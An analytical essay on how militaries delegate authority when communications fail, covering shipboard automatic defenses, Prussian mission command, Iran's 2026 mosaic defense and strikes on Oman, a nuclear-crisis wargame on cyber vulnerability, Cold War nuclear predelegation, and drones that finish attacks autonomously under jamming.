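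The practice suits a service that has long relied on its captains' judgment. The U.S. Navy's *Current Doctrine Submarines* called intelligent initiative by a subordinate "the most desirable quality in all echelons of command". If an enemy jams the radios, the fleet keeps fighting, but the admiral can no longer stop a mistake.

Even with a good link, a superior's power to veto a subordinate's decision may have little effect. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the Navy's investigation, the captain had told his superior that he intended to fire if the aircraft kept approaching, and the superior agreed but told him to warn it first. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing, while sailors reported that it was descending. The superior had formal authority to refuse, but he relied on the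 ship for information, and the ship fired only about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

### Automatic ship defense

A crew has far less than seven minutes to respond to a missile flying just above the waves. The earth's curve hides a missile at a height of 5 meters from a radar 20 meters above the sea until it is about 28 kilometers away. The missile then arrives in a little over 90 seconds at 300 meters per second, or in 35 seconds at 800. The ship has to detect the missile, identify it and get an interceptor to it in that time, so even asking an officer on the same ship may take too long.

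Navies therefore give some of the authority to machines. On ships with the American Aegis system, the crew can set conditions beforehand, such as a target's speed, height and direction. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets them unless a sailor stops it. The Phalanx gun, a last defense with an effective range of about 1.5 kilometers, can search, track and fire by itself. A missile flying at 300 meters per second crosses that distance in five seconds, so a sailor has very little time to stop the gun from firing once it is switched to automatic.

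The important human decision is when to switch the Phalanx gun to automatic mode, and crews have erred both ways. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles while the ship's Phalanx was not in automatic mode, killing 37 sailors. The Navy removed the captain from command. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips from the battleship *Missouri*, hitting the battleship with several rounds. The gun worked as intended in January 2024, when the destroyer *Gravely* used it in the Red Sea to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

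## How do armies and air forces fight when headquarters is cut off?

A general on land could nearly always get an order through eventually, if only by rider, but it often arrived too late to be useful. The Prussian army therefore gave officers an aim and let them choose how to reach it, a practice English-speaking armies now call mission command.

### The Prussian solution

Napoleon's defeat of Prussia in 1806 convinced a group of reformers that Prussian officers had waited too long for orders. Helmuth von Moltke, who took over the general staff in 1857, moved his armies along separate routes and brought them together only for battle. No headquarters could watch all of them, which gave him another reason to trust subordinates. He wanted orders to contain only what subordinates could not decide for themselves.

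On the night before Königgrätz, the decisive battle of the 1866 war with Austria, Moltke had no working telegraph line to the army he most needed, so an officer rode with an order to its commander, the crown prince. The order was to attack the enemy's flank with all his forces as soon as he could, and Moltke left him to work out how. The prince reached the field around midday the next day and decided the battle.

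In an order of this kind, the superior explains the purpose of the task, so that the subordinate can still serve that purpose if the task stops making sense. The superior also sets limits, such as a boundary with a neighboring unit or a bridge that nobody may destroy. Subordinates rely on shared training for whatever the order doesn't cover. Prussian officers worked through the same map exercises for years, so each had a fair idea of what another would do without having to ask him.

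Even so, initiative could do harm. At Spicheren in August 1870, a Prussian division commander attacked what he thought was a French rearguard and ran into a whole corps. Other commanders marched toward the sound of the guns and the Prussians won, but they lost more men than the French and disrupted Moltke's larger plan.

Mission command hands over less authority than predelegation does. When Eisenhower predelegated, he gave subordinates a decision he would otherwise have kept for himself. Under mission command, a captain might choose which side of a hill to attack, a choice his colonel never meant to make.

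### Why officers delegate when the radio works

Armies have valued mission command even as communications improved. The German army kept it while putting radios in its tanks, and the US Army adopted it in the 1980s, when communications were far better than in Moltke's day. Officers value it because the person on the spot usually knows more than headquarters. This is Dessein's argument for delegating to a better-informed subordinate, and it holds even if the link never fails.

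A good link tempts superiors to interfere. In Vietnam, American colonels and generals sometimes circled in helicopters above a single company and gave its captain instructions by radio. Subordinates can also avoid a link that their superiors are able to monitor. In May 1940, General Heinz Guderian kept advancing in France after his superiors had ordered a halt and then allowed only a "reconnaissance in force". He ran a telephone wire to his forward headquarters so that they could not listen to his orders by radio.

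Jamming has given armies a second reason to delegate. *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) reports on a panel where Matt Farmer, a US Army doctrine analyst, said that some operations had to be more decentralized because adversaries had gotten better at electronic warfare. Another speaker, Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, expected China and Russia to target the American network because so much US firepower depends on it.

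Officers need different preparation depending on why they are given authority. An officer who decides because he can see more than headquarters needs only the freedom to act. One who decides because he is cut off may need more than that, since the lost link also brought him information about the battle and he may now know less than usual.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery with a poor link to headquarters mistakenly shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could talk to battalion headquarters only through another battery. Their system classified the approaching aircraft as a missile aimed at their radar. They had authority to fire in self-defense and less than a minute to decide. The British inquiry concluded that the crew had lacked the wider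 view of the airspace that a proper link would have given them.

### Authorities that move when the link fails

Air forces find it harder to delegate than armies do. A bomber may need a tanker from one base and an escort from another, so planners in a single air operations center normally write one order a day for the whole force. A base that loses contact can fly the missions in the last order, but after a day or two it runs out of instructions.

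The US Air Force used to summarize its approach as centralized control and decentralized execution. Its 2021 basic doctrine publication instead uses "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution." Under distributed control, a senior commander still sets the aims, but officers below the operations center may direct the flying.

Air Force planners do this with what they call conditions-based authorities. Before the fighting, they list decisions that normally belong to a higher headquarters, the event that releases each one, and the commander who then receives it. An entry might say, for example, that a wing commander who has heard nothing for a set number of hours may choose targets from an approved list, or may accept a risk to aircraft that a general would usually have to accept. This is conditional authority, much like the San Diego paramedics' rules. (How such authority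 returns to the center once the link recovers is a separate problem.)

These lists matter more now because the Air Force plans to scatter its aircraft among many small airfields, so that a few missiles can't destroy them all. Scattering also makes the crews harder for headquarters to contact.

Even if the list of authorities allows a wing commander to launch a raid, the commander may have no way of knowing whether a tanker will be there to refuel the aircraft.

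The best-known exercise on fighting without a normal network is the US military's Millennium Challenge of 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the simulated enemy. He expected the American side to destroy or tap his electronic communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and gave his officers his general intent instead of detailed instructions. His forces attacked first and sank 16 simulated American warships, including an aircraft carrier. The organizers then returned the ships to the exercise and restricted what he could do. The result is weak evidence for delegation, because he could still reach his officers by courier and much of his success came from surprise.

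### Iran's 31 commands

A much larger test came in Iran in 2026. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which exists to protect the clerical government and operates alongside the regular army, had spent about twenty years preparing to lose its headquarters. General Mohammad Ali Jafari introduced the plan, known as mosaic defense, in 2005, and within a few years the Guards had split into 31 provincial commands. According to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, each has its own headquarters and chain of command. A provincial commander can also call on the Basij, a volunteer militia with perhaps a million members.

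The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) traces mosaic defense to Iranian studies of American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans, where strikes on highly centralized governments had often worked within weeks. The Iraq campaign impressed the Iranians most. Saddam Hussein's army collapsed within about 26 days of the 2003 invasion, according to Mohan's *Mosaic Defence* (2026).

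Fear of losing contact with Tehran was only one motive. Kasra Aarabi, a researcher on the Guards quoted in L'Orient Today's *Revolutionary Guard in command during war adopts a stricter stance*, says a province under attack was supposed to defend itself and also maintain the regime's "authority and power" there. Maintaining that authority would be useful against a rebellion even if communications were working throughout the country.

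Carvalho and Rego (2026) write in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* that Iran did not put the plan into effect in its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Israel slowed Iran's response by attacking missile sites and killing dozens of commanders in the Guards' missile force. Carvalho and Rego describe vacant posts and missile salvos that became less coordinated as the war went on, though Israel's destruction of launchers must have contributed to the loss of coordination.

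By then the provincial commands had existed for more than fifteen years, so their existence alone can't explain why Iran did better eight months later. Delegation within the Guards might help explain it. Before the next attack, they had delegated authority far down the ranks, according to senior sources in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. L'Orient Today adds that they had named successors up to three levels down. But Carvalho and Rego point out that Iran also had more warning in 2026, because it could watch American forces gathering. An army that expects an attack responds faster whoever holds the authority, so comparing the two wars doesn't isolate the effect of delegation.

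### The first day of strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. That day they killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the defense minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the commander of the Guards, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*. An Iranian army spokesman, Mohammad Akraminia, later claimed that Iran had responded "within two hours". He had reason to exaggerate, but the speed and scale of the response did surprise many observers.

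The next day the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He was describing wartime predelegation, about a day after the leader who gave the authority had died.

His statement doesn't make clear how much the units decided for themselves. "General instructions" might mean broad aims, as in mission command, or a list of targets to hit if they lost contact with Tehran. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) favors the idea that the plan was prepared in advance, because Iran struck the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. If so, the officers were closer to a British submarine captain whose letter orders him to retaliate, because somebody else had already made the decision.

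The provincial commands may also have played a smaller part in the missile strikes than most press accounts suggest. Mohan writes that each command holds its own missiles and drones. But the NESA Center's *Constrained Shield* (2026) notes that open-source assessments consistently place the ballistic missiles under the Guards' Aerospace Force, a separate branch. Carvalho and Rego say the full mosaic plan is meant to defeat a land invasion, which did not happen. A provincial officer could perhaps have launched drones at a port across the Gulf, but launching the longer-range missiles probably depended on delegation inside the Aerospace Force.

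### Who decided to strike Oman?

Oman was an odd target because it had been mediating between Iran and the United States only days earlier. On March 1, two drones reached its port of Duqm. One hit workers' housing and injured a man, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks, The Jerusalem Post reported. Araghchi was answering questions about attacks like this one when he made his remark about isolated units. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," he said, according to the transcript in *Iran's military units are acting independently* (Arab Times, 2026).

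Later writers have made Araghchi's explanation sound more definite than it was. Mohan quotes him as saying that the units "could not be reached directly", but the published quotations don't contain that phrase, which resembles The Soufan Center's summary of his statement. Araghchi also said that he and his colleagues had "already told" the armed forces to be careful about their targets. If that is true, somebody in Tehran could still reach at least part of the military.

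There are still good reasons to believe him. Iran gained very little by attacking Duqm with two drones, and it risked losing a mediator. By mid-April, Oman was still the Gulf state that Iran had targeted least, according to ACLED (2026), which records armed conflict. Khamenei had been dead for only a day at the time of the attack, and the reports of delegation before the war fit his account.

But other Iranian officials contradicted Araghchi's account that a unit had struck Oman by its own choice. Airwars (2026), which collects reports of civilian harm, lists a headline from the same day saying that Iran denied targeting the port. On March 3, after more drones appeared over southern Oman, the General Staff said that no Iranian military action had targeted Omani territory or ports, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026).

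Iran gave different accounts of two drone attacks on the Omani port of Salalah. After drones set fire to fuel tanks there on March 11, Iran's wartime headquarters called the attack "suspicious", according to Shafaq News' *Iran rejects responsibility for Oman port fuel tank attack* (2026). Madhyamam reports that the headquarters also accused the United States and Israel of staging it. When drones hit Salalah again on March 28, the Guards claimed the attack and said they had struck an American support vessel, according to The New Region's *Oman says targeted in 'heinous' Iranian drone strikes* (2026).

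In July the Guards openly claimed a strike on Duqm, the port whose earlier bombing Araghchi had disowned. They said they had hit facilities that supplied and refueled US naval vessels, according to Xinhua's *Oman summons Iranian ambassador over drone attacks* (2026). *Chaos in Iran's chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (Hilotin, 2026) points out that Araghchi had been in Muscat for talks the day before.

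The US Navy has had access to both Duqm and Salalah since 2019, so either port could easily have been on an Iranian list of American targets before the war. Araghchi may therefore have been partly right. A drone unit may have struck Duqm on March 1 without a new order, following a plan written in Tehran, when the people who might have spared a mediator were dead or out of touch. "Not our choice" would then be true of the decision to strike that day, but misleading because Tehran had already chosen the target. No public evidence identifies the unit or its orders, so it remains possible that the strike was deliberate and the denial false.

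Lost contact is a poor explanation for the later attacks, because commanders claimed them and gave military reasons for them rather than disowning a subordinate.

The Oman strikes also show a kind of mistake that the small model of delegation leaves out. In the model, a subordinate errs by acting when there is no attack. The drone crew at Duqm would have been right that a war had begun. Their mistake, if it was one, was their choice of target, and more evidence of an attack on Iran would not have prevented it.

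### Could Tehran stop its own forces?

A week into the war, President Masoud Pezeshkian tried to restrain Iran's military. On March 7 he apologized to neighboring countries and announced that the interim leadership council had ordered the military not to attack them unless attacks on Iran came from their territory, according to Argus Media's *Iran says to halt strikes on neighbours unless attacked* (2026). He said that the forces had lost their commanders and acted on their own authority. *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026) reports that he described their earlier permission as a kind of "fire at will".

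Missiles and drones were flying toward Gulf states even as Iran's president apologized for strikes on neighboring countries. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) took this as a sign that Iran's political leaders did not fully command the armed forces.

Leaders can also lose command while communications still work. The Guards had answered only to Khamenei, as Fortune (2026) noted, so they may have received the president's order and ignored it. Better radios would not have settled the dispute over Pezeshkian's apology, which he softened after conservatives attacked it, according to The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*.

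The ceasefire of April 7 was a better test, because Iran's leadership had agreed to it. Iranian strikes continued that night. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, blamed damaged communications and advised Iran to "get the carrier pigeon" to its troops in remote places, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will 'Stay Ready'* (2026). That explanation also made his own bombing campaign look effective. ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026) instead attributes the attacks on four Gulf states the next morning to the bombing of an oil refinery on the Iranian island of Lavan. Both explanations could be true, each for different units.

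Most of the later evidence points to units that could stop when someone with enough authority ordered them to. There were serious violations in early May, including a large missile attack on the United Arab Emirates, but the Pentagon said the ceasefire still held, according to Washington Examiner's *Ceasefire is ongoing despite Iran's missile attacks* (2026). PBS News' *US military accuses Iran of ceasefire violation* reported that in a later exchange the Guards announced they had retaliated for an American strike. Iran attacked an air base in Jordan on July 28 after a four-day pause in strikes, and Akraminia presented the attack as a deliberate decision to strike first.

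### What Iran gained and paid

Iran kept fighting after losing its supreme leader and much of its high command, which is what the Guards had designed the system for. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that dispersed units would be harder to find but would also do less damage, because they could not concentrate their fire. Mohan reports that large coordinated salvos did give way to sporadic launches. Some of that decline must have come from lost launchers and missiles, but nobody outside Iran can say how much.

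The diplomatic damage is easier to see. Gulf governments had lobbied for peace talks before the war. By April their position had hardened, and Qatar was among those demanding reparations, according to ACLED. Turkey and Azerbaijan also accused Iran of attacks in the first week, and the head of Iran's armed forces denied both unusually directly. Commanders' advance authority to strike may not have caused all of these attacks, but it made it hard to check Iran's denials or trust its promises.

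Iran's leaders delegated authority but also changed how decisions were made at the top. After the 2025 war they created a Defense Council to speed up wartime decisions, and in 2026 the surviving Guards commanders took more power for themselves. Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026) reported in late April that Iran no longer had a single undisputed clerical arbiter. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) counts Ahmad Vahidi, who took over the Guards after his predecessor's death, among the officers at the center of Iranian decision-making. The Guards' leadership thus gained authority from politicians while units within the Guards were given more authority of their own.

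Sharifi reports in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, made six senior military appointments within 48 hours in August. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* that the appointments largely formalized a command structure that had existed for several months. If that is right, Tehran probably had working control of the Guards again before they struck Duqm in July.

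## Does fear of losing contact really cause delegation?

Iran's commanders before the 2026 war and Eisenhower in 1957 each had several reasons to delegate authority. We can't rerun either case with safe communications to isolate the effect of fearing their loss. Researchers can come close in a wargame, because they control which threats the players face. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports on a wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran from 2018 to 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams.

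### A wargame about hacked launch orders

The players included naval officers, diplomats, graduate students, Silicon Valley technologists and nuclear specialists from Sandia National Laboratories. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and 71% were American. They played in teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with a neighbor of equal strength. Both countries had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

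In the milder of two crises, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the more severe one, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. All 115 teams played the milder crisis, and 97 also played the more severe one.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. A *vulnerable* team learned that the neighbor had a cyberattack that would probably work and would stop the team from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. It was unclear how to fix the weakness. An *armed* team had the same kind of cyberattack to use against the neighbor. Some teams were both vulnerable and armed, and some were neither. The researchers made the attack more powerful than they thought a real one was likely to be. If players ignored this attack,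 they would presumably ignore a weaker one too.

Each team wrote a plan and ticked its actions on a list of sixteen. No opponent replied, so the teams never saw the consequences.

| Condition | Number of teams (milder, severe) | Nuclear alert in milder crisis | Nuclear attack in severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and armed | 30, 26 | 38% | 11% |
| Armed only | 27, 24 | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerable only | 30, 23 | 28% | 0% |
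| Neither | 28, 24 | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the severe one, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, including almost 90% of the armed teams. Teams that were only vulnerable were the least likely to put their forces on alert.

The gap in alerts during the milder crisis could easily be luck, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in five. Luck is a less likely explanation for the nuclear attacks. Armed teams made all of them despite being about half of the teams, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

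In the game, no team that was only vulnerable fired its nuclear weapons first. Strategists had long worried that leaders who expected to lose control of their weapons would do so, and Ashton Carter, who later became US defense secretary, warned of this in 1987. In surveys, 60% of players on the teams that were only vulnerable said after the milder crisis that the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the severe one. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

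The evidence that vulnerability held players back is weaker than these figures suggest. Teams that were neither vulnerable nor armed didn't use nuclear weapons either, and in the milder crisis they went on alert just as often. The claim therefore depends mostly on what players said about themselves. The game better supports a narrower claim, that fear of being cut off didn't push players into striking first.

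Players were much less cautious about the cyberattack itself. In the severe crisis, 82% of the teams that were armed but not vulnerable used it, as did 92% of those that were both. Over 30% of the teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans anyway.

### Teams that gave up the launch decision

Some vulnerable teams responded by letting someone else, or a machine, decide to launch. Schneider and colleagues quote four such plans. In the milder crisis, a team that was both vulnerable and armed planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate after a nuclear attack or a "successful attack on our NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). Under this plan, an officer could have launched nuclear weapons in response to a hack.

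The other three plans came from teams in the severe crisis that were only vulnerable. One team planned to emphasize "dead hand orders". Another wanted to bring its command system "to an autonomous level", a phrase too vague to show whether a person would still have made the decision. The third planned to declare that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate after a nuclear attack or if the country lost the war.

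In at least three of the plans, the team wanted the enemy to know about the delegation. This supports the idea that leaders delegate partly to make an attack on their communications pointless. One team put the word "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been planning a bluff.

Schneider and colleagues say that "many teams" turned to delegation or automation, but they don't say how many, though they did count the teams that described plans to disable the enemy's nuclear forces (43 in the severe crisis). The list of sixteen actions had boxes for a nuclear alert and a nuclear attack but none for delegation, so the evidence for delegation comes from what teams chose to write.

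Vulnerable teams filled in about 109 plans across the two crises, so four plans would be just under 4%. That is a minimum, because the researchers quoted examples rather than giving a full count, and a team could have agreed to delegate without writing it down. The researchers also don't say whether any team with secure communications delegated, so we can't tell from the game whether the vulnerability raised the rate of delegation, or by how much.

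The best evidence of a causal link is one player's survey answer. Asked how the vulnerability had affected the team's plan, the player wrote that it had "incentivized devolution and autonomy of nuclear command". So at least one group delegated, or wanted to, because it feared losing contact.

Delegating was also easier in the game than it would be in a real government. The teams had no officers who might misread a radar screen, and no allies who might object. Still, many vulnerable teams apparently wanted to keep the decision for themselves if they could. They planned to patch the weakness or show that their network could survive an attack, although their instructions offered no way to fix the weakness.

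A later form, the Hoover Institution's *Strategic Plan* (2023), corrects the main defect. Players can tick a box to predelegate launch authority and say whether this applies on credible warning of a launch or when there are concerns about controlling the weapons. Another box automates the launch. The form appears to belong to the series of games described in Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, which tested the effects of early-warning networks and of cyber weaknesses in the weapons platforms. If researchers compared the answers across conditions, they could measure how often vulnerability leads to delegation and separate the effect of a cut link from that of a slow one.

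### What else could explain predelegation?

Feaver and Geers trace nuclear predelegation to the speed of an attack, the chance of surprise, and technology so specialized that few people could train to use it. They also say its main benefit is protection against an enemy who cuts communications or kills the leadership. Commanders also favored it because they wanted more freedom to act.

The wording of an order can help show whether leaders delegated because they feared short warning or lost contact. If they feared only lost contact, the permission should apply only when the commander can't reach them. The air defense authority of 1956 didn't have this limit, and neither did the authority for two of the four emergencies in Bundy's 1964 summary. By this crude count, short warning explains about half of the American policy.

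Surprise matters mainly because it shortens the warning and makes the president more likely to die before giving an order. But delegation doesn't seem to depend on expecting a surprise attack. British officials gave Bomber Command authority to retaliate even though they thought an attack without warning highly unlikely.

Specialist knowledge is a poor explanation for why presidents let American generals decide only in an emergency, since the generals understood the war plans far better than any president on ordinary days too. It does help explain who received the authority. A four-star commander knew what the weapons would do, while the secretary of agriculture, who is in the line of succession, almost certainly did not.

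The commanders' wish for freedom is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to Feaver and Geers, General LeMay argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed that he had this authority in practice. But in 1957 he said that he would destroy Soviet planes before they took off. That had nothing to do with losing contact, because Washington would still have been standing. He may have used the danger of losing contact to argue for a freedom he wanted anyway. His successor, General Thomas Power, told Congress that he held "conditional authority".

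Officers ask for delegation even when their communications are working. Feaver and Geers quote David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who was asked about micromanagement in 2014. He recommended giving authority to the people "who are closest to the problem".

Even so, generals needed the president's agreement. LeMay made his argument seven years before Eisenhower approved the authority to retaliate. By then the Soviet Union had bombers that could reach Washington, and the president was a former general who trusted his commanders. The bombers made LeMay's argument much more credible, so fear of losing contact probably mattered, but it's impossible to say how much of the change was due to Eisenhower himself.

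### Locks, aircraft and money

Presidents who worried about losing control could also change the weapons or the communications. In late 1960, members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, in some cases guarded by a single American sentry. Weapons scientists proposed a coded lock, the permissive action link, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered it for the weapons assigned to NATO.

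A president who feared only losing contact would have opposed these locks, because a crew can't use the weapon until it receives the code. Kennedy also feared that an ally, a thief or a junior officer might use a bomb without permission. But he still allowed delegation. Feaver and Geers report that during the Cuban missile crisis, four months later, the NATO commander, General Lauris Norstad, had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

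A lock can even make predelegation easier to accept. If only the senior commander holds the codes, a major at an isolated airfield can't use his bombs when the radio fails, even if he believes he has the authority. The president can then delegate to one general with less worry about that general's subordinates.

Commanders sometimes resisted the locks. Blair, the former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years so that crews would always have them. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, officers defeated a device that civilians had relied on to prevent unauthorized launches, because they wanted to be sure crews could launch when ordered.

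Strategic Air Command also always had a command aircraft in the air, code-named Looking Glass, with a general aboard, from February 1961 until July 1990. Later versions could launch land-based missiles by radio. The president had his own flying command post, the Navy flew relay aircraft for its submarines, and for much of the Cold War the Air Force kept rockets that could broadcast a recorded launch order.

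The Pentagon repeatedly concluded that all this might not be enough. *A Historical Study of Strategic Connectivity* (Webb, 1982) was a top secret history of the problem written for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the National Security Archive published thirty years later. It cites a 1971 study that found that a small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable the military's worldwide command system. According to other studies, the president's flying command post was vulnerable to the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, and attackers might cut the warning time to seven minutes.

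According to the Defense Science Board's 1978 report, a president in Washington during an attack could command the forces until he was killed or try to escape, "but not both".

The warnings led to heavy spending. President Carter added $1.3 billion to the budget for command and communications, bringing new spending to $11.2 billion for fiscal year 1982. President Reagan's program for the following year came to more than $14.7 billion. According to Webb, Reagan ranked this work first among the nuclear programs but listed it fourth in public. Between 1978 and 1980, the share of missile launches that American satellites detected rose from about 60% to 96%. By 1981, 70% of Strategic Air Command's bombers could communicate by satellite.

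The National Security Archive asks whether Pentagon studies exaggerated what Soviet forces could do. The answer matters a great deal for judging the real danger but less for explaining delegation, because leaders act on the danger they believe exists.

### Did better links replace delegation?

Some of these measures replace delegation and others depend on it. A relay aircraft transmits the president's order to a submarine that could not otherwise receive it, so the captain has less need to decide alone. A flying headquarters such as Looking Glass keeps a general alive after the president is dead, but this is of little use unless the general is authorized to give orders. Looking Glass may have made predelegation more practical by ensuring that someone survived to use the authority.

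The dates don't suggest that improved communications led presidents to take authority back. A 1960 Pentagon study called American command "fragile, and highly vulnerable to a surprise attack", and the studies of the 1970s were nearly as bleak. Johnson narrowed the predelegation instructions between those studies, and if Ford revoked them, he did so before Carter and Reagan spent most of the money on better communications. If predelegation instead continued through the late 1980s, Carter and Reagan kept it despite that spending.

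The reported withdrawal under Clinton and the completion of the submarine locks both came after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the model of delegation, they followed a fall in *a*, the chance of attack, rather than in *d*, the chance that an attack would break the link.

Leaders can also respond by deciding sooner. If the president orders retaliation while enemy missiles are still in flight, he doesn't need a link that survives their arrival. The Joint Chiefs studied this option in 1981 and found that American forces would probably fail to launch in time if an enemy attacked the command network first. They asked for better communications to make a timely launch possible. This option keeps the decision with the president, but he has to make it within minutes and on a warning that may be false, so a government that refuses to delegate can still end up with a more dangerous system.

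Stronger networks have drawbacks besides expense. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes redundancy, such as backup sensors and parallel radio links, as the standard defense, but notes that it gives people more information to process. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that a network with many small centers and many paths between them survives attack best. But governments keep few centers that can order a launch, because each additional one is another place where a rogue official could issue an order. A government can therefore add routes fairly freely for ordinary messages, but for launch orders it may have to accept some fragility or trust more people.

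She also warns that delegation makes small faults more dangerous. If crews already have authority and their weapons are on alert, even a minor cyberattack that confuses them could lead to an accidental launch.

### How strong is the pressure?

Fear of losing contact seems strong enough to make leaders consider delegation, but not to determine whether they delegate. American officials heard much the same warnings for two decades while presidents kept, narrowed and perhaps revoked the delegated authority. Soviet leaders responded to the same fear by tightening control.

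Leaders are more willing to delegate authority over an action they would have ordered themselves. Eisenhower probably would have ordered the use of nuclear weapons in a major European war, while Khrushchev apparently would not have ordered it in Cuba.

Delegation is also safer when subordinates can check whether the condition for acting has been met. The British government could tell Bomber Command to wait for a nuclear attack on the country, which is hard to mistake for a broken telephone line. A hack is much weaker evidence, because its victims may not know who did it or whether their equipment has just failed, so the team that would have let officers retaliate for an attack on its command network chose an unusually dangerous condition.

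The time available may matter most. Engineers need years to build a survivable network, while a leader can give permission in an afternoon if the terms are simple. Eisenhower's terms were not simple, and they took two and a half years. The players in the wargame had about three hours for both crises and no means of repairing their communications. Those conditions are close to ideal for delegation, yet many players still tried to repair the link.

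Iran was in a similar position after June 2025. In the eight months before the next war, it had little hope of building communications that could survive American and Israeli bombing, but it could tell its officers in advance what to do.

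## Has jamming moved targeting decisions from people to drones?

In many drone attacks, jamming has moved control of the last few seconds from pilots to machines. A person usually still chooses the target before the machine takes over. Russia and Ukraine have also tried drones that choose their own targets, but jamming explains those less well.

The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies into its target while watching video from its camera. The pilot has to steer until impact, when the radio link is usually weakest.

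### Why a nearby jammer beats a distant pilot

A drone's receiver has to pick the pilot's signal out of whatever else arrives on the same frequency. In free space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance it has traveled. If the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power, then at the drone

jammer's signal ÷ pilot's signal = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

If a drone is 10 kilometers from its pilot and 1 kilometer from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal reaches it 100 times stronger than the pilot's. At 250 meters from the jammer, the difference is 1,600 times. To match the jammer at 1 kilometer, the pilot would need 100 times the power, which would also make him easier to find.

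Radios can tolerate a good deal of jamming, for example by hopping between frequencies. Suppose a receiver works until the jammer's signal is 1,000 times stronger than the pilot's. If the pilot is 10 kilometers away, the link fails within about 316 meters of the jammer (10 kilometers divided by the square root of 1,000). A jammer with ten times the power extends that range to 1 kilometer. Moving the pilot back to 20 kilometers doubles the jammer's range.

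CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 meters around valuable equipment. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour crosses 300 meters in about 11 seconds, so it has to fly without its pilot only briefly. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said that Ukraine's own jamming frequently interferes with its drones.

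Drones can also lose their link to the operator without jamming. In July 2026 Mykola Volokhov, the commander of a Ukrainian drone unit, said that AI takes over when a drone descends so low that the operator's antenna loses line of sight to it, according to Объектив's *Чтоб не случилось то, что в «Дюне» и «Терминаторе»* (2026). This could happen, for example, when a pilot attacks a soldier in a ditch.

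### What can a drone do when its link drops?

The most cautious choice for a drone that loses contact is to give up the attack and return. But that wastes the flight, and the drone may not find its way home if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. It can instead hover and wait, or hold its course. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a "cruise control" that keeps a drone's height, speed and direction constant so that it can fly out of the jammed area, according to CSIS. The pilot can then look for a target.

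Once the pilot has found a target, the VGI-9 can lock onto it and steer the drone the rest of the way, which is called terminal guidance. While the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, such as steering toward the thinnest armor on a tank.

A drone can also search for its own target. The people who launch it choose an area and the kinds of object it may attack, and its software picks which one to attack.

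| Behavior without a link | Who chooses the target | Last chance for a person to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Returns or lands | Nobody | No attack takes place |
| Hovers or holds course | The pilot, if contact returns | After contact returns |
| Continues to a locked target | The pilot, before losing contact | When the link drops |
| Searches an area | The drone, among kinds of object that people selected | When the link drops, or at launch if it never had one |

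People give a drone part of the targeting decision when they have it search for a target, but a drone with a locked target only carries out a person's decision.

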